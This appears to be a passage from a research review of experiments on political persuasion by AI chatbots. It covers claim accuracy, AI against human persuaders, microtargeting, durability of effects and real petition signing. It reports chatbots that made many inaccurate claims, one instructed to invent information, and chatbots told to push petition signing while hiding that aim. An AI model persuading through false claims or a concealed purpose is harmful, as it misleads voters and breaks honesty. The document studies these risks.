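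Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that a campaign could achieve an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with the average of 9.4, by combining the most effective model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would make about 22 claims per conversation, compared with 6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the versions provides better evidence. Versions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models trained to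 imitate successful conversations also became 4.9 percentage points more accurate and remained about as persuasive as before.

### Chatbots without facts

If chatbots persuade people by using facts, a chatbot that can't use them should persuade less. Lin and colleagues tested this in Canada and Poland with chatbots that had to avoid facts. The chatbot supporting Poilievre raised stated votes for him by 7.2 pp when it could use facts and by 2.5 pp when it couldn't. The restriction made no statistically significant difference to stated votes for the other three candidates, Carney and the two in Poland.

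Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that forbidding a model to use facts may also make it worse at conversation in general. It might then persuade less for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, helps to separate these explanations because it included a chatbot that could use facts but wasn't told to persuade. Conversations with that chatbot reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as conversations with the standard persuasive one. A chatbot that tried to persuade without evidence reduced belief by only 3.8 points. The objection about restricted models still applies to the 3.8-point result, but the 11.6-point result suggests that facts can change minds even when the chatbot isn't trying to. However, conspiracy theories are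 claims about what happened, so evidence may bear on them more directly than on a choice between candidates.

### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

Ordinary people could match GPT-3 in 2022, but models have improved a great deal since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, with much stronger human persuaders, using conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants each discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text message, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

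The researchers tried to find good human persuaders and motivate them. They first recruited 132 ordinary people from a survey panel. For a stronger group, they held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in the tournament, canvassing and debating groups could win up to £1,000.

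AI persuaded more than every group. The table gives average effects on agreement, in percentage points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
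| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

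The last row of the table may make coaching look less useful than it was, because it compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the coaching experiment, while the row above uses AI conversations from all the experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the uncoached debaters with the AI in the debaters' own experiment, the gap was 6.0 pp.

No individual persuader in the study seems to have been better than AI. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, counting the coached debaters twice, and none was above the AI average of 13.9 pp. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater. The researchers had adjusted extreme results towards the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three individuals scored significantly above AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

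### AI at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slower AI was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the ordinary version, even though conversations with the two had almost the same number of turns. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

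This result also limits what we can conclude from the contest about persuasion in person. Typing is slow, and the rules made it slower because nobody could paste in prepared text and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a canvasser on a doorstep can say far more in 95 seconds than these debaters could type. An AI that spoke aloud would lose some of its advantage, since a listener can't take in 294 words in a second. The researchers did not test speech, and the professional canvassers had to persuade strangers in writing, which is different from their usual job.

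### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades better than people because it can put more factual claims into a conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 per conversation, and a slowed-down version made about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human.

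Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. The fit was closer than in the 2025 study, where the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences between all the versions tested and 75% among commercial models.

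A close fit across 13 averages is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the groups differed in many ways besides the number of claims, and the researchers did not randomly vary that number while holding everything else constant. For instance, longer messages contain more claims, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers included both in the analysis.

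The debaters' results don't fit perfectly either. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slower AI, which made 12. When the researchers compared people and AI at the same number of claims, people were 1.4 pp more persuasive if the slower AI was included (interval −0.1 to 3.0) and 0.9 pp less persuasive if it wasn't (−3.0 to 1.1). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The number of claims could therefore explain most of AI's lead over people, but each claim may be more persuasive when a good debater makes it.

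It is also unclear why more claims would make a message more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections.

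How worrying the result is depends on which explanation is right, since someone who finds the one argument relevant to them has learned something, while someone impressed by the length of a list may not have. The evidence on accuracy is not reassuring, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

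The explanation may also apply only to attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations that taught people more had a larger effect on their attitudes, but did not make them more likely to sign a petition.

### Leading models and campaign videos

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with the kind of video that campaigns already use. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot, a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for eligibility, or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 pp, and the campaign video by 13.5 pp. Here the figures refer to percentages of people, because the researchers reduced the answers to support or no support.

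One short video moved opinion on the policy by 13.5 pp, far more than advertisements for presidential candidates, which usually move stated votes by less than 1 pp. Opinion on this policy was evidently easy to move in a survey, so the ratio between the chatbot and video effects is more informative than either figure alone. The chatbots were about one and a half times as effective as the video, but they also had more time. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot.

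The researchers planned the same comparison for an argument against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They used the result for a video from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with an adjusted 5.9 for the video. This comparison is weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned to either the chatbots or the video.

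In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four of the newest models on both issues. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Some chatbots were instructed only to persuade, while others were given the fact-based instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The table shows the effect on support in percentage points.

| Model | Average | Plain instruction | Fact-based instruction |
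|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The averages are uncertain, with standard errors of 3 to 5 pp, because effects varied with the issue and the side the chatbot argued for. The gap between first and last place is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude moved support by 16.7 pp and Grok by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. An older Claude model had also come first in August, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the contests with human persuaders. But companies replace their models every few months, so the ranking could soon change.

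The fact-based instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and it had no overall advantage across all the models. This fits poorly with the idea that more facts mean more persuasion. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Attitudes did not change more in conversations that used sources and numbers more prominently. They changed much more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as contacting a state representative, and less in those where it challenged the person's position.

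These ratings don't directly contradict the claim-count explanation, because they measure the prominence of evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, not the number of claims. A chatbot with a plain instruction may already give plenty of facts. The associations may also arise because people's reactions affect which tactics the chatbot uses. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone has started to agree, and more likely to keep arguing with someone who hasn't.

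## Does tailoring a message to the individual voter make it more persuasive?

A chatbot can write a different argument for every voter, and many people fear that these tailored arguments will be unusually persuasive, a fear that predates chatbots. In 2016 the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million people to target political advertisements at American voters, and its chief executive claimed it had successfully exploited their psychological weaknesses. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes those claims as most likely exaggerated.

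Microtargeting covers at least three practices, which need different data. A campaign can test finished advertisements and show each group of voters the one that works best on people like them. It can give an LLM a voter's profile, such as a personality type or a list of demographic facts, and have it write a message to fit. Or it can ask a voter what she believes or cares about and respond to that. So far, in the experiments that measured attitudes, writing to a profile has made messages little more persuasive. Responding to what voters say they care about looks more promising, though fewer studies have tried it.

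### Tailored compared with what?

Suppose half the voters in the race between Rivera and Novak rent their homes and half own them. Rivera's campaign has a message about rents, one about property tax and one about the local hospital. The table shows how many points each message adds to her average rating, compared with no message.

| Message | Renters | Homeowners | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 5 | 1 | 3 |
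| Property tax | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Hospital | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tailored (rents to renters, property tax to homeowners) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without data on its voters, the campaign would send everyone the hospital message and gain 4 points. Tailored messages gain 5, so tailoring adds 1 point. A researcher who compares tailored messages with no message will report an effect of 5 points, and one who compares them with mismatched messages, sending messages about property tax to renters and about rents to homeowners, will report 4. Both numbers are correct for those comparisons, but they overstate the gain from tailoring because the campaign would not choose either alternative.

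Tailoring can even make a campaign less persuasive. If the hospital message raised ratings by 6 points, the campaign would do 1 point worse by tailoring, even though matched messages would still raise ratings by 4 points more than mismatched ones.

Comparing tailored messages with randomly chosen ones has a similar problem. In the example, a random choice among the three messages raises ratings by 3.3 points on average, so tailoring appears to add 1.7 points. Harukawa (2021) made this comparison with advertisements from the 2020 presidential race. Showing people the advertisement predicted to work best on them lowered their intention to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points relative to showing them a random one. Some of that difference may come from avoiding weak advertisements, which a campaign can do by testing them, without knowing anything about individual voters.

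### Choosing among finished advertisements

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested messages in advance and used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people. They then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to four groups, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. One group saw the message predicted to suit them, based on characteristics such as age, gender and party. A second saw a randomly chosen message, and a third saw the single message that had done best overall, which is a more demanding comparison for a tailored message. A control group saw no persuasive message.

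Choosing messages by one characteristic of the voter was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best message. For example, if the best message moved attitudes by 2 points, messages chosen this way would move them by up to 3.4. This advantage appeared for messages about immigration, but it depended on the issue. Using more characteristics, such as age and moral values as well as ideology, did not make the messages more persuasive.

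David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." He evidently meant targeting that combines many facts about each person, because targeting based on one fact did help. A campaign that wants this advantage therefore needs good message testing more than detailed data on voters.

A campaign can also choose whom to contact without changing the message, as Working America did when it concentrated on responsive voters. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that research on digital campaigns has often overlooked this possibility by looking only at average effects. An experiment that compares two messages on the same people can't measure the advantage of choosing whom to contact, which is separate from any advantage from tailoring.

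### Advertisements written for a personality

Much of the evidence for AI tailoring comes from studies of personality. Simchon and colleagues studied openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new things. They used a language model to score how well each of ten real political advertisements from Facebook would appeal to people high in openness. British participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was from 1 to 5 and filled in a personality questionnaire. In two further studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it.

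People gave slightly higher ratings to advertisements that matched their personality. For the real advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08. The drop was 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that matched advertisements remained more persuasive even with a pop-up warning.

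Simchon and colleagues calculate that typical matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, and point out that smaller margins can decide elections. But they count people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. Someone can think an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind, so the figure doesn't measure votes gained. The AI studies also compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, rather than with a version written for everybody. In Rivera's case, that comparison would have given 4 points instead of 1.

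*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The studies tested 33 effects of matching a message to its reader, of which 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most of the tests were about products such as phones and trainers, but some used speeches on climate change that appealed to different moral values, such as loyalty or fairness.

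In the strictest political test, each person read only one speech. People rated the speech as more effective when it matched their political ideology, but matching did not detectably change how much money they said they would give the politician.

Only the last of Matz and colleagues' seven studies compared tailored messages with generic ones, and it tested consumer advertisements, not political messages. People who saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. A tailored advertisement for trainers made no detectable difference. The researchers acknowledge that their other six studies can't show whether matching a message to the person makes it more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so.

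### Demographic profiles and measured attitudes

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured attitudes and included all the comparisons in the Rivera example. Participants gave details about themselves, and GPT-4 wrote each of them a message of about 200 words while they waited. The message was tailored to their real profile, tailored to a false one, or untailored and written without personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved agreement compared with a control group.

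| Issue | Tailored to real profile | Tailored to false profile | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, tailored messages did 1.7 points better than mismatched ones and 1.4 points worse than untailored ones. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, but on China and NATO the untailored messages did significantly better. The NATO results show why the untailored comparison matters. Without it, the researchers would have concluded that accurate tailoring raised the effect from 1.0 to 5.6 points, but the untailored message achieved 8.4 points with no personal data. The renewable energy results are less informative because support was already so high that no message could raise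 it much.

Using more facts about a person did not make GPT-4's messages detectably more persuasive. GPT-4 used between one and nine facts about each person, and each additional fact changed the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, though the true change could easily be zero. Which facts GPT-4 used also made no detectable difference.

People who read a message tailored to their real profile were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read an untailored one to say it would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves, but the tailored message was no more persuasive. This may explain part of the disagreement between studies, since a study that asks people to judge a message can detect a good fit even when the fit doesn't change their attitudes.

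Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage to tailoring. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one on immigration and one on political topics in schools, with a total of 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages arguing against each person's existing view, which were either generic or based on a long profile that included age, religion, income, occupation, party and ideology. Most of the versions they tested moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and the tailored message did not do clearly better than the generic one. Tailoring also had no clear advantage when they asked about voting for a candidate who shared the message's position. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, but could have missed a smaller one.

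### Why a profile may not help

One reason may be that the tailored messages made much the same arguments as the generic ones. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, and these arguments overlapped heavily, although the messages differed in presentation. The researchers wanted this overlap so they could test customisation without also changing the quality of the argument. Their result is therefore little guide to what would happen if a model found a quite different argument for each person.

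Models have also used profiles poorly. Matz and colleagues planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but it tended to write one sentence per trait instead of a single coherent appeal, so they used only each person's most distinctive trait. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or may write to a stereotype that puts off members who don't fit it.

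A profile may also contain too little information. Two Catholic Democrats aged 52 can oppose the same policy for different reasons, and a model given only their age, religion and party can't match its argument to each person's reason. Or the most persuasive case for a policy may be much the same for everyone, so even a perfect profile would add little.

### Debates with GPT-4 and a corrected result

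A debate experiment seemed to provide much stronger evidence for tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

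When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, not that it persuaded 81% more people. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

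That comparison pits an AI with personal data against a person without it, so it can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) replaced that result with an estimate that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07).

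The evidence is only slightly weaker at 0.07 than at 0.04, and it isn't strong at either value. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, so the results are consistent with a large benefit from tailoring or with none. Human opponents did not do detectably better with the data than without it.

The result is also hard to apply to campaigns because participants were assigned a side to defend. People who have to defend a position often talk themselves into it, and participants tended to move towards their assigned side in every kind of debate except those against GPT-4 with personal data. Some of GPT-4's advantage in those debates may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves. Campaigns don't face that problem when voters argue for what they already believe.

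### Personal data in longer conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data in their British study, and they tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to add a person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions. Another was to train models on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. The most elaborate was to use all of this information to train the system that chose the most promising of several possible replies.

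Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), making the average conversation about 5% more persuasive. No method added as much as 1 point in any of the studies. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one was large enough to show that tailoring had a positive but very small effect.

The study's wide range of issues matters because results vary so much from one issue to another. In Hackenburg and Margetts's work, tailoring looked mildly useful on digital privacy but harmful on China. An average over hundreds of issues is a better guide to what a campaign should usually expect, though it could hide larger gains on a few.

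Even a chatbot without personal data can tailor its arguments to some extent by responding to what the person writes. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a campaign gains by knowing something about people before the conversation starts. Answering their objections as they come up could have a larger effect, but the experiment did not measure that effect separately.

In their Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues tried to remove this kind of tailoring too, using a chatbot that had to avoid adapting its arguments to the person. The restriction made no clear difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. But the experiment had too few participants to detect an effect as small as the one in the British study. It is also hard to hold a conversation without adapting to the other person at all.

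In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tailored conversations to people's moral values. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. They gave the chatbot each person's answers to a questionnaire about values such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, and it framed its arguments to match. After about six exchanges, support for transgender rights was between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the control group, depending on the question.

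This comparison is with no message, so it can't show how much of the effect came from tailoring. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for indirect evidence in the transcripts. Attitudes changed more in conversations that stayed closer to the person's values. However, the researchers did not randomise how well the chatbot matched those values, and people who were already sympathetic may have talked about their values more openly, making them easier to match. People assigned to a conversation were also more likely to drop out (12.2%, compared with 1.5% in the control group), although the results held after the researchers adjusted for this.

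### Issues and beliefs that voters name themselves

The largest gain over a strong generic message comes from a study that changed what the advertisement was about. In *Issue-Based Microtargeting*, Patrick Liu and Yamil Velez, political scientists at Columbia University, used LLMs to produce audio advertisements for candidates in a hypothetical election. They tailored some to the listener's demographics, some to their personality and some to issues the listener had named as personally important. They compared these with a generic advertisement about affordability, one of the top-performing messages of the 2024 campaign.

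Tailoring messages to voters' demographics or personality had mixed effects. Advertisements about a listener's own priorities raised support for the candidate by more than 10 percentage points compared with an advertisement about affordability. According to Liu and Velez, that is about a quarter of the effect of sharing the candidate's party.

A real campaign would probably gain less, because voters may already know where its candidate stands on the issue they care about. A candidate who promises each voter that a different issue comes first also risks being found out. Still, the result is consistent with the success of the abortion-rights letters in Oregon, which also followed a survey of voters' views.

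A campaign can also tailor a message within a single issue by choosing which of a person's beliefs to challenge. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025, forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*), Velez, Liu and Clifford had an LLM ask people about an issue they felt strongly about and identify the belief they described as central to their position. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read an AI-written argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or an unrelated text.

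In the experiments, arguments weakened the beliefs they addressed, but they changed attitudes towards the issue more, and for longer, when they addressed the belief people had given as the reason for their view. This helps explain why correcting a false belief often leaves someone's overall view unchanged. For example, a man who opposes nuclear power because he thinks nobody can store the waste safely may accept that it is cheaper than he thought and still oppose it.

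However, the experiments compared tailored arguments with arguments about a belief the person hadn't mentioned, rather than with the best generic argument. Those arguments may be weaker than the one a campaign would choose for everyone, so the experiments are better evidence for the explanation than for the size of the gain from tailoring.

Arguments about a person's strongest convictions can also backfire. An earlier study, Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues*, used GPT-3 to write arguments against people's positions on the issues they cared about most. When the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, people became more extreme in their original views. Milder arguments did not have this effect.

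The British chatbots could also see people's own explanations of their views, so it is less clear why tailoring helped them so little. One possible reason is that people would have made many of the same points during the conversation anyway, whereas an advertisement can't adjust to what a reader says. Another is that the researchers chose the issue, so personal information could affect only how the chatbot argued, while in the study by Liu and Velez it determined the advertisement's topic. Nobody has yet compared these two uses of the same information in one experiment.

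### Older and newer models

The mostly positive personality studies used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, while the debates and both experiments that found no clear advantage for demographic tailoring used GPT-4. The studies therefore don't disagree because weak early models failed where later ones succeeded. Hackenburg and Margetts expected that more powerful models might do better and described their result as a likely lower limit.

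Hackenburg and colleagues later tested models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and the gain from tailoring was still under 1 percentage point, at 0.43. An experiment like Argyle and colleagues' couldn't detect an advantage that small, so the new result is consistent with the earlier ones. The newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025. Later models may be better at working out what would persuade a particular person, but they will probably write better generic messages too, and the value of tailoring depends on how much more persuasive the tailored messages are than the generic ones.

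## Do the changes last, and do they lead to action?

Researchers measured most of the effects so far by questioning people minutes after a conversation ended. But a voter who talks to a chatbot in September may not vote until November, and voting takes more effort than answering a survey question. A few research teams have surveyed their participants again weeks or months later. Others have asked people to sign a petition or donate money, as well as rate their agreement.

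### Follow-ups after weeks and months

The shortest follow-up in the table comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues. They paid registered voters to discuss social media with a chatbot, which argued for a favourable view of it with some people and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

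| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy issues | 1 month | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | More than 1 month | 34% or 26%, depending on the method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

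The last row comes from the contests between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone who had taken part to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 people did, typically ten months after their conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points (pp) to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero (interval −1.1 to 1.9). AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

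Together, the studies suggest that an effect shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. If a 12.9-point effect kept only 40% of its size each month, about 0.1 points would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten, well below the 1.9 points that remained. This inference is rough because the experiments used different models, subjects and participants, and nobody has followed one group of people through all these intervals.

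The percentages are also of effects of different sizes. About 14% of a 12.9-point effect is 1.9 points, while a third of the effect in the American election experiment is a gap of about 1 point between rival chatbots, or about half a point for each chatbot.

The ten-month result weakens two earlier doubts. A difference that survives most of a year is unlikely to come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although that could still account for some of the 11 points that vanished. The result also counts against the idea that AI's long, fast messages work by leaving people no time to think of objections. Attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade sooner, so in that case AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it kept at least as large a share of its original size.

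### Who comes back, and how researchers measure what is left

Some participants never answer the follow-up survey. If those who stayed persuaded were more likely to return than those who had changed back, persuasion would look more durable than it is. Nearly a third of the roughly 4,050 people who had discussed policies in the contests are missing from the ten-month figures. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and AI still had a lead over humans after the researchers adjusted for missing participants. They calculated the 12.9-point starting figure and the later 1.9-point figure from the same conversations, so the drop doesn't come from a change in who answered. But they had not planned this follow-up when they designed the experiments.

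In the American election experiment, 16% of participants did not return. When Lin and colleagues made the pessimistic assumption that the conversation had no lasting effect on these people, the share of the change in candidate preference that remained fell from about a third to a quarter.

The one-third figure has a more serious weakness in its method. Suppose a voter rates herself 50 on the scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, 44 right afterwards and 48 a month later. She has kept 2 of the 6 points, or a third. The team estimated this share across all participants with a regression that predicts each person's change after a month from their change right after the chat.

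This calculation counts every change between the first two answers, whatever caused it. Another voter might have a settled view of 44 but answer 50 the first time because he is in a hurry. He then answers 44 twice, and the regression counts this as a lasting change, though the chatbot did nothing. Including people's first answers in the regression, as the team did, does not solve the problem. When two slightly careless answers reflect the same stable opinion, each helps to predict a third answer, even if nobody was persuaded. The simulations the team used to justify the method leave out this kind of error in the first two answers.

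Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids the problem. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For stated votes, support for Harris was still 2.97 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one (interval 0.44 to 5.50), almost the same gap as on the day of the conversation. The gap in support for Trump had shrunk from 2.22 points to 0.04 (interval −2.55 to 2.64). This is odd, because in the regression changes in support for Trump appeared to last better (63%) than changes in support for Harris (50%).

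The team preferred the regression because a group comparison needs far more people to detect an effect that has shrunk. In their simulations, the group comparison detected a remaining effect in 41% of the scenarios, while the regression detected one in 85%. So the weak result for candidate preference doesn't show that the effect had disappeared, but it does make "about a third" a loose estimate. The randomised comparison is consistent with anything from none to most of the effect remaining.

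People who remembered something about the conversation did not keep detectably more of the change than people who remembered nothing. There was also no clear relationship between how much of the change people kept and how closely they had followed election news.

### Months before the vote, or in the last week

In the American experiment, one chatbot moved stated votes by about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign that held 100,000 conversations would gain about 1,300 stated supporters on the day. If a third of the effect lasted a month, it would still have a little over 400. A conversation held in the spring would probably have very little effect by November. Most of the early effects of ordinary campaigning that Kalla and Broockman collected had also disappeared by election day.

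If effects fade, a campaign could wait until the last week before the vote to persuade people. The follow-ups in the table all came after at least three weeks, so they can't show how much of an effect remains after a few days. One hint comes from the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot slipped arguments about a universal basic income into ordinary conversations. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the week before. But the estimates are imprecise, and people's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so chance or other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

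A conversation close to the election leaves voters less time to forget it, but, like late canvassing, it may persuade fewer people in the first place. The American chatbot experiment took place about two months before the vote, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

A campaign could also talk to the same voters several times. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might get bored. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need testing.

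### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition, the treatment of pigs and the voting system. Most people then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that purpose. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

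To sign the petition, people who said they were willing had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it, and click to sign. The researchers counted only those who finished. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

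The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and several new strategies aimed at action. The new strategies can't explain the whole increase, because an instruction to give facts about the issue was used in both experiments and raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

The first experiment included three other measures. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot gave 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep money they had raised, rather than redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Finally, they made 2.3 more clicks in a task that let them earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Only this task took sustained effort, and its result was the least convincing because the effect was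 no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

### Why the most persuasive chatbots did not get the most signatures

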